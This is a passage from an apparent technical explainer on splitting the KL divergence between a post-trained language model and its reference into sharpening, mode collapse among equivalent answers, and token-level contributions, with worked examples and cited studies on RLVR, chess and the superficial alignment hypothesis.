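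The ceiling of −log p, where p is the reference model's probability for its most probable output, applies to any form of sharpening, not just the power distribution. For example, it covers a change that cuts off all but the few most probable tokens. Sharpening multiplies the most probable output's probability by at least as large a factor as any other output's. That probability can't exceed 100%, so the factor is at most 1/p. No output's log-ratio can therefore exceed −log p, and neither can their average, which is the KL divergence.

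This gives a quick test that needs no fitting. The test compares the token-level KL at each position of a response with a ceiling, which is minus the log of the reference's highest next-token probability. If the KL exceeds the ceiling, the change at that position cannot be pure sharpening of the next-token distribution, and the excess is a lower bound on the KL that sharpening leaves unexplained. The earlier greeting had a KL of 6.9 nats. If the reference's most likely first token had a probability of 20%, the ceiling was 1.6 nats, and at least 5.3 nats came from something else. A position with a KL below its ceiling might still involve no sharpening, as an example below shows.

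The token-level ceiling does not rule out sharpening of whole responses, which can greatly raise the probability of an unlikely token if that token leads to a relatively likely response. In the "Yes" and "Well" example, the ceiling at the first token is −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, but whole-response sharpening with α = 2 produces a KL of 1.84 nats there.

For whole responses, the ceiling is the surprisal (minus the log-probability) of the reference's most probable response. Huang and colleagues note that finding that response is intractable in the worst case. Any response will do for a conservative test, because none can have a lower surprisal than the most probable one. One can generate a response by always taking the reference's most probable token, and use its surprisal as the limit. But this test is weak for long responses. If the top token has a probability of 80% at each of 300 positions,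 the limit is 67 nats, and the KL divergence of many trained models will not reach that.

### Fitting the exponent and splitting the KL

For an actual estimate, choose the α that minimises the KL of the trained model *p* from the sharpened reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_p[\ln p]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_p[\ln q]+\ln Z_\alpha$$

The slope of ln *Z* with respect to α is the average of ln *q* under the power distribution, so the minimum lies where

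$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\alpha}[\ln q]=\mathbb{E}_p[\ln q]$$

At the best α, the sharpened reference's outputs have the same average log-probability under the reference as the trained model's outputs. Mattei and Loureiro show that the equivalent fit on sampled data is convex, so any minimum is the global one and simple bisection will find it.

At that α, the total KL splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q_\alpha\,\|\,q)}_{\text{sharpening}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\alpha)}_{\text{residual}}$$

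To prove this, we subtract the residual from the total, which leaves the average over *p* of ln(*q*_α/*q*), or (α − 1) 𝔼_*p*[ln *q*] − ln *Z*. At the minimum, ln *q* has the same average over *p* as over *q*_α, so this expression equals the formula for KL(*q*_α‖*q*) above.

The proof requires the slope to be zero at the best α, which must therefore lie inside the allowed range. If the search stops at an upper limit such as 10, the drop in KL is still a fair measure of how much the sharpened reference explains, but it no longer equals KL(*q*_α‖*q*). If the trained model always picks the reference's most probable output, the best α tends to infinity, the KL equals the ceiling, and all of it is sharpening. An α of 1 means no sharpening, and a best value below 1 means the closest power of the reference is flatter than the reference itself.

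Here are three trained distributions, all compared with the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). KL and entropy are in nats.

| Trained distribution | Total KL | Entropy drop | Best α | Sharpening part | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) | 0.091 | 0.304 | 2.00 | 0.091 | 0 |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | 0.105 | 0.261 | 1.64 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| (0.75, 0.05, 0.20) | 0.216 | 0.211 | 0.98 | 0.000 | 0.216 |

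The first row is the power distribution itself. In the second, training removed the least likely option and rescaled the others. The remaining options keep their ranking, and this change would ordinarily be called sharpening, but the power form accounts for only 43% of the KL divergence. The residual can therefore include sharpening of a different shape, so it isn't necessarily all new behaviour.

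For a language model, the same calculation works on next-token distributions:

1. Sample responses from the trained model, and keep both models' full next-token probabilities at every position.
2. For a trial value of α, raise the reference's distribution at each position to that power and rescale it.
3. Adjust α until the average of ln *q* under the sharpened reference, added up over all positions, matches the average under the trained model.
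4. Add up the sharpening part and the residual over the positions, and divide each by the number of responses.

With one α shared across all positions, the split is exact for the totals but generally not at individual positions. Fitting a separate α at each position always explains at least as much, and the gap between the two results shows whether training sharpened some positions more than others. But the separate fits are flexible enough to overstate the share due to sharpening. If only two tokens have any real probability and training kept their order, some α fits that position perfectly, whatever caused the change. The number of positions that exceed their ceilings is also worth reporting.

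Whole-response sharpening requires a different check, because *Z* is a sum over too many responses to compute directly. If the trained model is a power distribution of the reference over whole responses, then ln *p*(*y*) = α ln *q*(*y*) − ln *Z* for every response to a given prompt. One can sample a few dozen responses to the prompt, score each under both models and plot ln *p*(*y*) against ln *q*(*y*). Under pure sharpening, the points fall on a straight line with slope α and intercept −ln *Z*. Points far from the line are evidence against pure sharpening.

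When the points don't fall on a line, *Z* has to be estimated separately, and the weights that Azizi and colleagues use in their sampler can be used for this. Responses are sampled from the reference at temperature 1/α. At each token of a response, the probabilities of all possible next tokens are raised to the power α and summed, and the product of these sums is the response's weight. The average weight estimates *Z*. This estimate is correct on average, but the weights differ enormously between long responses, so a few of them dominate the result.

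### Why the entropy drop is a poor substitute

It is tempting to skip the fit and look at how much entropy the model lost. Adding and subtracting the reference's entropy in the earlier formula for KL gives an identity that contains this drop:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\big[H(q)-H(p)\big]+\big[\mathbb{E}_p(-\ln q)-H(q)\big]$$

The first bracket is the drop in entropy. The second is the rise in reference surprisal (average surprisal under the reference model) from the reference's own outputs to the trained model's. One might call the first bracket sharpening and the second novelty.

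The third row of the table shows why that is wrong. The entropy drop accounts for 0.211 of the 0.216 nats, or about 97%, and surprisal rises by only 0.006. But training cut the second option from 30% to 5% and doubled the third from 10% to 20%, which reversed their order, and sharpening cannot do that. Surprisal hardly changed because the increase in the most likely option's probability lowered it by about as much as the swap raised it. The best α is slightly below 1, and the sharpening part is less than a thousandth of a nat. The total is also well below the ceiling of 0.51 nats, so the ceiling test would have missed this case. Sharpening the reference until it lost the same amount of entropy would have produced a KL divergence of only 0.049 nats.

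The identity can also overstate the share due to sharpening. In the first row, where the change is pure sharpening, the entropy drop is more than three times the total KL, so it can't be read as a share. The drop exceeds the KL because sharpening makes outputs less surprising to the reference, which makes the second bracket negative.

Matching entropies has a similar weakness, because two distributions can have the same entropy and favour different outputs. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-7B with an RLVR version after raising the RLVR model's temperature until the two have about the same output entropy. On the AMC23 maths problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, against 0.6 for the base model. This is a sensible control for comparing how varied the two models' answers are, but it can't restore the reference's preferences.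 Raising the temperature of the trained distribution in the third row would still leave the third option ahead of the second.

### A fit on chess moves

The most complete published test of this kind uses chess, where a program can list every legal move and check which one is best. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human games, then applied SFT and reinforcement learning on puzzles. In SFT, the models learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, using only chess notation. In reinforcement learning, a model received a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

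The sharpening fit used a model with 50 million parameters, pretrained on 4.6 billion tokens. For each puzzle, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 reasoning traces, scored every legal move after each trace and averaged the results into one probability distribution over moves. They then found the α that minimised the average KL of the later model from the sharpened earlier one, as in the procedure above. They judged the fit by how much this sharpening reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models. The R² in the table measures how well a straight line fits the log-probabilities of the moves.

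| Change measured | Best single α | JS divergence explained by it | Median explained with α fitted per board | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining to SFT | 0.57 | −1% | 9% | 0.40 |
| SFT to RL step 50 | 1.05 | 3% | 16% | 0.68 |
| SFT to RL step 250 | 1.27 | 16% | 42% | 0.60 |
| SFT to RL step 500 | 1.27 | 14% | 39% | 0.57 |
| SFT to RL step 750 | 1.35 | 17% | 49% | 0.56 |

Reinforcement learning sharpened the model on average, and more so as training went on. But by step 750 a single α explained only 17% of the divergence, and R² had fallen from 0.68 to 0.56, so the later model looked less like a power of the SFT model even as α rose. The entropy of the move distribution fell from 1.37 to 0.71 nats over the same training. Someone looking only at entropy would probably have concluded that sharpening accounted for most of the divergence.

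The best-fitting α varied widely between boards. At step 750 its median was 1.72, and the middle half of the boards ranged from 1.14 to 2.81. When each board had its own α, sharpening explained a median of 49% of the divergence, with the middle half ranging from 8% to 93%. Part of the gap between 17% and 49% comes from fitting each board separately, which is more flexible. Another part comes from the averaging, since the 17% figure gives more weight to boards where the model changed a lot, while the median counts every board equally.

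A single exponent fits the change from pretraining to SFT worst, explaining none of it. The best α is 0.57, so if anything SFT flattened the move distribution. The share can be slightly negative because the fit minimised KL but the score used JS divergence. With KL for both, it could not go below zero. Because the score used JS divergence, the 17% is also not a share of the KL, and that share could be higher or lower.

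The low R² values may be partly due to noise, since there were only 128 traces per puzzle. The noise would matter most for moves with tiny probabilities, which count as much as the others in this regression. At step 50, the best α was only 1.05, but a third of the variance in the log-probabilities was already unexplained. Fitting the SFT model to itself, with two separate sets of traces, would show how much of the unexplained variance is noise.

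Shen and colleagues also divided the puzzles into five groups by difficulty and sorted the boards in each group by what happened to the correct move. On easy puzzles, the most common change was amplification, in which the correct move was already among the model's top three and gained probability. Two other changes became more frequent on harder puzzles. In tail discovery, a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three. In wrong-mode amplification, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the wrong move that the SFT model had preferred gained probability. In one of the hardest puzzles, reinforcement learning made an initially unlikely correct move the model's most likely one, though a wrong move kept substantial probability.

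Sharpening would tend to produce both amplification and wrong-mode amplification, depending on whether the model's most likely move was right. Tail discovery is the clearest evidence in the study against pure sharpening of moves, because a move can enter the top three only by overtaking another, and sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which doesn't change their order. It is less clear that tail discovery amounts to new content. A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, so an even spread would give each one about 3%, and a model that plays a move 4% of the time will play it at least once in 16 attempts nearly half the time.

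### From chess to prose

The poor fit in the chess result is evidence against uniform sharpening of the move choice, but it doesn't show how far training sharpened complete responses, each consisting of a trace and a move. Even if reinforcement learning had sharpened complete responses perfectly, averaging over traces would generally give a distribution over moves that is not a power of the old one. A move that follows from a few very probable traces could overtake one that follows from many improbable ones, just as "Yes" overtook "Well" above.

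Prose also differs from chess in ways that would change the estimate. Two sentences may give the same answer, while two chess moves are always different actions, and a power distribution gives equally probable wordings the same probability. The chess fit also rescaled probabilities over legal moves, so layout, greetings and length could not affect it. In a chat model, changes in these could make up much of the KL, and many of them would go into the residual. Every chess move takes four tokens, but written responses vary in length, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) notes that the power distribution favours shorter responses because they tend to have higher probabilities. If training made responses longer, as it often does, a whole-response fit would count that against sharpening even if the model had become more certain at every step.

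The few comparable fits on language are all token-level, and the largest exponents come from a method designed to sharpen. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards the power distribution of a larger model, with a target α of 4. To measure how much this sharpened the model, they took the initial model's 200 most probable tokens in each context and fitted a line to the trained model's log-probabilities against the initial model's. The median slope was 2.02 when the loss contained only the whole-response term, and 1.14 after ordinary distillation on the model's own text. A token-level fit can therefore detect whole-response sharpening, but these results don't show how much sharpening usual post-training produces.

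The slope also depended on the text used to measure it, and fell from 2.02 to 1.21 on text that the initial model had written. A fit meant to explain KL(trained‖reference) should use the trained model's text, because the KL is computed on that text. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues warn that the slope is mostly noise where the initial model is nearly certain of the next token, and they report it only where the entropy is high enough.

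A slope should always be reported with a measure of fit. Applied to the third row of the earlier table, their weighted regression gives a slope of 1.38, which looks like clear sharpening, but the R² is only 0.40 and the KL fit shows no sharpening. The regression weights each option by its reference probability, so the second option's fall from 30% to 5% dominates the result, and the option that doubled has less influence.

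*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) comes closer to the procedure described here. It uses 240 partial responses to fit one exponent to a model that had trained on its own output without rewards. The best exponent was 1.10, which left an average residual of 0.046 nats per position. This residual can be expressed as a share only by comparing it with the total KL on the same text. In seven of the 240 contexts (about 3%), the original and trained models disagreed on the most probable token by a clear margin, which no temperature can produce, even one chosen separately for each context. The most probable token stayed the same in most contexts, but this is a weak test of sharpening because the less probable tokens can still change order.

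Fine-tuning can also change a model's outputs in ways that no change in sampling temperature reproduces. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned to produce outputs with specified frequencies against the original models, sampled at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 held-out prompts. No temperature matched the fine-tuned models' combination of valid outputs and correct frequencies, even when the best temperature was chosen for each prompt afterwards. The task requires particular probabilities instead of a single right answer, so it is a hard case for sharpening, and a temperature change would probably come closer to reproducing the effect of RLVR on maths. None of these fits gives the sharpening share of the KL for an ordinary RLVR run on language, although the next-token probabilities from an exact KL calculation are enough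 to compute it at the token level.

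## Mode collapse among equivalent answers

Suppose a reference model words the same answer in 16 equally likely ways, and the trained model always uses the same one. The KL is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, although the answer hasn't changed. None of this is sharpening, because raising 16 equal probabilities to any power leaves them equal. The power fit from the previous section therefore counts all 2.77 nats as residual, along with any KL from new content.

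Settling on one of *N* equally likely options always adds ln *N* nats of KL divergence. This grows slowly with the number of options (100 options add only 4.6 nats), but the contributions of separate choices add up. If a response has ten places with four equally likely wordings each, and training fixes every choice, the total is 10 ln 4, or 13.9 nats. A standard opening such as "Alright" is the same kind of change at a single position.

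Exact ties are rare in real models, but near-ties behave much the same way. If one wording had a probability of 7% and the other 15 had 6.2% each, it would take an exponent of about 60 to raise the first to 99%. A fit with one exponent for the whole response is very unlikely to produce a value that high, so most of the KL divergence stays in the residual. If training settled on one of the other 15 wordings, no exponent above 1 would raise that wording's probability. The ceiling test misses the tied case too, because its limit for 16 equal options is also 2.77 nats.

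### How a small difference in reward settles a choice

As the previous section noted, the best distribution under a KL penalty of strength β is the reference times exp(reward/β), rescaled. Call it *G*, and let *Z* be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the result by rewriting the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,G)$$

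Only the last term depends on the trained model *p*, and it vanishes when *p* equals *G*. In a comparison of two responses, *Z* cancels and leaves a formula for their odds:

$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)}=\frac{q(y_1)}{q(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A reward gap of Δ between two answers multiplies their odds by exp(Δ/β). If β = 0.05 and one of two equally likely wordings earns 0.2 more reward, perhaps because the reward model scores its tone slightly higher, the odds change by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. Their probabilities go from 50/50 to about 98/2. The KL is 0.60 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two equal options. The penalty is only 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, while the average reward rises by 0.096, about three times as much. If one of 16 equally likely wordings had the same advantage over all the others, its probability would rise to 78%, and the KL would be 1.67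 nats.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) uses the odds formula to argue that a model can lose its diversity by solving this objective correctly. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by about 10⁴³. Better exploration or more computing power would only bring the model closer to a distribution concentrated on one answer.

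When the better answer starts out less likely, β determines which answer is more likely after training. In one simulation, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the worse one was 6.7 times more likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the preference flips at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

### When the rewards are equal

In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. The reward gap between any two correct answers is then zero, so the formula keeps their odds the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity too, because a correct answer that was rare stays rare relative to the others. But if a model keeps those odds, none of its KL divergence comes from narrowing its choice among correct answers.

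Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference restricted to its correct responses. His example has three correct responses with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones with 0.25 each. The filtered model raises the correct responses' probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and its KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that always gives the first correct response has a KL of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is 1.61 nats more for the same accuracy.

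Real training runs often incur this extra KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most collapsed to 1, which was more likely under the reference model, so some must have collapsed to 2. Collapsing to 2 doesn't sharpen the reference distribution, and it isn't the optimum of the training objective either.

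Mode collapse happens partly because the objective barely distinguishes an even split between two equivalent answers from always giving one of them. Collapsing to one answer raises the KL penalty by β ln 2, which at β = 0.001 is 0.0007, against a reward of 1. Small random effects in training can easily outweigh that difference.

Ordinary gradient updates also favour options that are already common. In the simplest case, a model has one adjustable score per option, and an update raises each score in proportion to the option's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two correct options have probabilities of 60% and 20%, and wrong ones share the rest. The average reward is 0.8, so the two scores rise in the ratio 0.12 to 0.04, and the odds between them widen even though their rewards are equal. Cui and colleagues (2025) traced the fall in entropy during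 RLVR to a related effect among tokens, in which an update makes an already likely token more likely when it earns an above-average reward.

Sampling adds to this, because training can reward only the responses it draws. Among 16 samples, a correct response with a probability of 10% appears at least once 81% of the time, but one with a probability of 1% appears only 15% of the time. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this selection bias, and prove that a correct response is at least as likely to gain probability as a less probable correct one. They also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which correct responses gain in proportion to their starting probability. But proportional gains keep the ratio between correct responses the same (30% and 10% might become 60% and 20%), so in their model the loss of variety among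 correct answers comes from selection bias.

Dymetman's explanation is that a network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, so training has to choose among imperfect substitutes. In his example, one substitute is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers, with a KL of 0.44 nats. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of the time, with a KL of 1.22 nats. When β is below about 0.064, the second scores higher on the objective because its five extra points of accuracy outweigh its extra KL. This explanation is plausible for long responses, but it doesn't account for the 1-or-2 task, where the model can represent a mix of the two answers. When GX-Chen and colleagues added enough reward to the rarer answer to cancel the reference's preference for the other, many runs of the same model reached a nearly even split.

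*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to maximising average reward, with the KL penalty only opposing it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that an answer receives less reward as it becomes more common.

Rewarding the best of *k* attempts is a less direct remedy. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy is still the reference times an exponential of the reward, but β now depends on the prompt. With *k* = 4, the effective β is 250 times its original size on a prompt where the optimal policy succeeds 90% of the time, and about a third of its original size where it succeeds 10% of the time. This shifts KL from easy prompts to hard ones. The optimal odds between two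 correct answers to the same prompt are still those of the reference.

### Raters who prefer typical text

Human preferences can create reward gaps between answers of equal quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour text that feels familiar, and model the reward as true quality plus a weight *a* times ln *q*(*y*). Substituting this into the optimum gives

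$$G(y)\;\propto\;q(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{a}{\beta}$$

Among answers of equal quality, typicality bias produces exactly a power distribution of the reference model. A power fit over whole responses would therefore classify the effect as sharpening, and 16 wordings that were equally likely under the reference would remain equally likely. So typicality bias can explain why models settle on the joke that was most likely under the reference, but not why they would settle on one that was no more likely than the rest.

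To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated *a* of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Increasing the difference in log-probability between the two responses from one standard deviation below its mean to one above raised the chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

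These estimates can't go straight into the formula for γ, because *Verbalized Sampling* measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With β = 0.05, inserting 0.57 directly gives an exponent of 12.4. For a 100-token response, the equivalent weight on the whole response is 0.0057, which gives an exponent of only 1.11, or 6.7 if β = 0.001. The evidence for the bias is good, but how much sharpening it causes depends heavily on β and response length.

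### Measured losses of variety

Much of the early evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who compared training methods in 2024 and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback gave less varied outputs than SFT. Later results depend a good deal on what one measures. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, using the reinforcement-learning algorithms GRPO and RLOO. They then took a separate set of open-ended prompts and sampled ten responses to each at temperature 1.

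| Model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning (embeddings) | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| After GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| After RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |

The first measure, a count of distinct short runs of words, rose. The second, the average distance between numerical representations of the responses, fell by about an eighth. The third changed little relative to its standard error of about 0.25. Someone who looked only at the wording would have concluded that training increased diversity. The starting model had already been through chat training, so it may have lost much of its variety before the experiment began.

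The starkest results come from prompts that ask for a random choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for a uniform choice, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the gap between the options' logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) exceeded 14 nats. With two options, a 14-nat gap gives odds of about 1.2 million to one, and still 1,100 to one when sampling at temperature 2. If the reference chose evenly, KL(reference‖trained) would be about 6.3 nats, while KL(trained‖reference) would level off at 0.69, as in the earlier 50/50 example.

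Collapse is common after preference training, but post-training doesn't always cause it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs were more varied than the data they should match, and that SFT could bring diversity closer to the target whether it started too low or too high.

### Grouping responses by meaning

To estimate how much of a KL is a choice among equivalent answers, one can sort responses into groups with the same meaning. Let *P*(*g*) and *Q*(*g*) be the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give a response in group *g*. The chain rule then splits the KL exactly:

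$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\underbrace{\sum_g P(g)\ln\frac{P(g)}{Q(g)}}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g P(g)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid g)\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid g)\big)}_{\text{within groups}}$$

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the reference model gives each half the time, using 16 equally likely wordings for each. The trained model gives the right answer 90% of the time and always uses the same one of the 16 wordings for each answer. The change in accuracy adds 0.37 nats to the KL divergence and the fixed wording adds 2.77, so 88% of the total comes from choosing among equivalent responses.

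For real models the procedure is as follows.

1. Sample a few hundred responses per prompt from each model at temperature 1, and pool them.
2. Group the pool without looking at which model wrote what. For maths, the final answer may be enough. For short free text, a common rule puts two responses together if a second model judges that each implies the other.
3. Estimate *P*(*g*) and *Q*(*g*) from the counts, and calculate the between-group KL.
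4. Subtract it from the total KL, estimated token by token as described earlier. The remainder is the within-group KL.
5. Compare each model's entropy between groups and within them. The between-group entropy comes from the counts. For the within-group entropy, average −ln *q*(*y*) + ln *Q*(*g*) over the reference's responses, and do the same with *p* and *P* for the trained model.

The within-group entropies show whether the within-group KL reflects mode collapse. If the trained model's entropy has fallen sharply, the model has settled on fewer wordings. If its entropy is unchanged but the KL is large, the model has replaced one varied set of wordings with another.

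The reference's within-group entropy is also a useful benchmark for the within-group KL. If the trained model always used one wording drawn at random from the reference, the expected within-group KL would equal that entropy, which is 2.77 nats in the example. A within-group KL of 7 nats would mean that the trained model uses wordings the reference rarely produced, such as a new persona marker. This comparison averages the reference's entropy over groups, weighting each group by its probability under the trained model, *P*(*g*).

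Two errors are likely when estimating between-group KL from samples. First, a group that never appears among the reference's samples gets an estimated probability of zero, which makes the estimated KL infinite. Zero appearances in 300 samples means only that the group's probability is probably below 1%, so if the trained model always answers from that group, a sensible report is "at least 4.6 nats". Second, random variation in the counts makes the estimate positive even when the true between-group KL is zero. Comparing two halves of the reference's own samples gives an idea of the size of this error.

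The choice of groups matters more than either error. Merging groups lowers the between-group KL or leaves it unchanged, and splitting them does the reverse. The between-group share ranges from none of the KL, when all responses are in one group, to all of it, when each response is its own group. Judgements of equivalence can also be inconsistent. A may match B and B may match C while A and C seem different, and the result then depends on the order of comparison.

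If long reasoning traces are grouped by final answer, the within-group KL covers thousands of tokens of reasoning. That reasoning may include a better method or new checks of the result, so treating it all as equivalent would be a serious mistake. It is safer to group first by answer and then by method, and to report the results at both levels.

### When lost variety is lost content

Whether two answers are equivalent depends on what someone will use them for. If a model always tells the same joke about coffee, that matters little to someone who wants one joke, but someone who asks for five gets only one distinct joke. The problem is worse in a survey simulation, where the spread of answers is the result. A model that always chooses the most common opinion gets that spread wrong, even if each reply is reasonable.

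In maths, the effect of losing variety depends partly on how many valid solutions a problem has. Gai and colleagues found that rewarding higher entropy during training helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH500. Penalising entropy had the opposite effects. When only one answer is right, most of the variety that training removes may be errors. When several methods work, losing the rarer ones may lower pass@k on hard problems while doing no harm on easy ones.

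Variety missing under one prompt may still be available under another. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several responses with their probabilities, instead of a single response. This raised the average score for variety of meaning from 30.0 to 62.5 on jokes and from 11.4 to 21.9 on poems. In creative writing, it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity without further training. A model with a large KL on "tell me a joke about coffee" may therefore still be able to produce many other jokes, and asking it for five is a quick way to check.

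## Finding the tokens that carry the KL

Sequence-level KL is a sum over tokens, so we can measure how much each token contributes. This matters because a KL of 40 nats could come mostly from greetings and bullet points or mostly from names and numbers. Computing the KL at each position is routine, but deciding what each token does in the response is difficult, and misclassifying tokens can make a change in behaviour look like a change in style.

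### Labelling tokens by role

1. Sample responses from the trained model and calculate the KL over the full vocabulary at each position. With single-token log-ratios, a role could have a share below zero or above 100%.
2. Rank the positions by KL and note how many of them it takes to reach half the total.
3. Give each token a role, such as layout (headings, list markers, symbols around formulas), discourse marker ("However", "First"), persona marker, refusal phrase, fact, number or reasoning step. The end marker should have its own role. Whoever assigns the roles shouldn't see the KL values.
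4. Add up the KL in each role, and compare the role's share of the KL with its share of the tokens.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, divide the share of KL by the share of tokens and call the result the KL concentration. If role *r* has *K_r* of the total KL *K*, and *N_r* of the *N* tokens, then

$$C_r=\frac{K_r/K}{N_r/N}=\frac{K_r/N_r}{K/N}$$

The right-hand form is the role's average KL per token divided by the average for all tokens. A role with a concentration of 1 has the same share of the KL as of the tokens. The upper limit is *N*/*N_r*, which is 50 for a role with 2% of the tokens and 2 for a role with half of them.

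Here is an invented example, a response of 200 tokens with a KL of 30 nats.

| Role | Tokens | KL (nats) | Share of tokens | Share of KL | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona markers | 4 | 9.0 | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| Discourse markers | 10 | 4.5 | 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Layout | 20 | 7.5 | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Facts and numbers | 36 | 3.0 | 18% | 10% | 0.56 |
| Other prose | 130 | 6.0 | 65% | 20% | 0.31 |

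Persona markers have a high concentration of KL, but 70% of the total lies in other tokens. A report should therefore give both concentration, which identifies the tokens that changed most, and share of KL, which measures how much of the total they explain. The low concentration for facts and numbers doesn't show that the content stayed the same, because raising the probability of a single fact from 5% to 100% adds only about three nats.

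Most of the KL of a phrase usually falls on its first token. Once a response contains "Rem", both models give the rest of "Remember" a high probability, so the remaining tokens add almost nothing. Yang and colleagues found that when their models wrote a number digit by digit, the difference between the models' predictions fell on the first digit. Averaging over the seven tokens of a seven-digit number therefore gives a low KL even when the models' predictions of its value differ. It is better to treat a number or a set phrase as one unit, add up its KL, and report the KL per unit as well as per token.

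It also helps to record both the token the trained model wrote at each position and the token the reference model ranked first. If the trained model begins its reply with "The" where the reference model would have begun with "Sorry", labeling "The" as ordinary prose hides that training removed a refusal.

### Counting ranks

This kind of analysis became popular as a test of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that alignment training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed the hypothesis after SFT on only 1,000 examples produced a good assistant. That result supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because we can't infer what changed in the model from the amount of training data.

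In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position they gave the base model, Llama-2-7B, the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. They called tokens outside the top three "shifted". They repeated the comparison on Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, two models post-trained with SFT only. Across the three pairs, 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted, and many of the shifted words were the same.

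Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic. "Thank" and "Hello" open a reply politely, "Here" often leads into a list, and "Rem" starts a closing reminder. Words used in warnings and refusals, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", were also common among the shifted tokens. Most words that conveyed knowledge were unshifted. Asked for the smallest breed of dog, the chat model answered "Chihuahua", which was also the base model's first choice at that position. The two models differed less later in the response.

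The 77.7% and 92.2% figures count tokens by their rank under the reference model, which is a poor guide to their KL. Suppose a trained model gives probability 1 to every token in a 200-token response. The reference gave 74% to each token it ranked first, 22% to each one it ranked second or third, and 1.8% to each of the rest, the shifted tokens. With the proportions that Lin and colleagues found, the top-ranked tokens would add 47 nats, those ranked second or third would add 44, and the shifted tokens 63. The 92.2% of tokens in the reference's top three would then account for 59% of the KL. Much of that could be sharpening, which never changes the top-ranked token. So we can't tell where the KL is from the statement that "post-training changes only 8% of tokens".

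The base model's prediction at "Chihuahua" also depended on the context, which already contained the beginning of a helpful answer that the base model might not have written on its own. KL uses the trained model's context too, so if training made a model mention a drug's side effects, most of the KL might fall on the "However" that introduces them.

Lin and colleagues then asked how much of an assistant's behaviour a prompt alone could bring out. Their prompt, URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long and contains general instructions and three example answers written in a typical assistant's style. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated safety. The table gives the averages.

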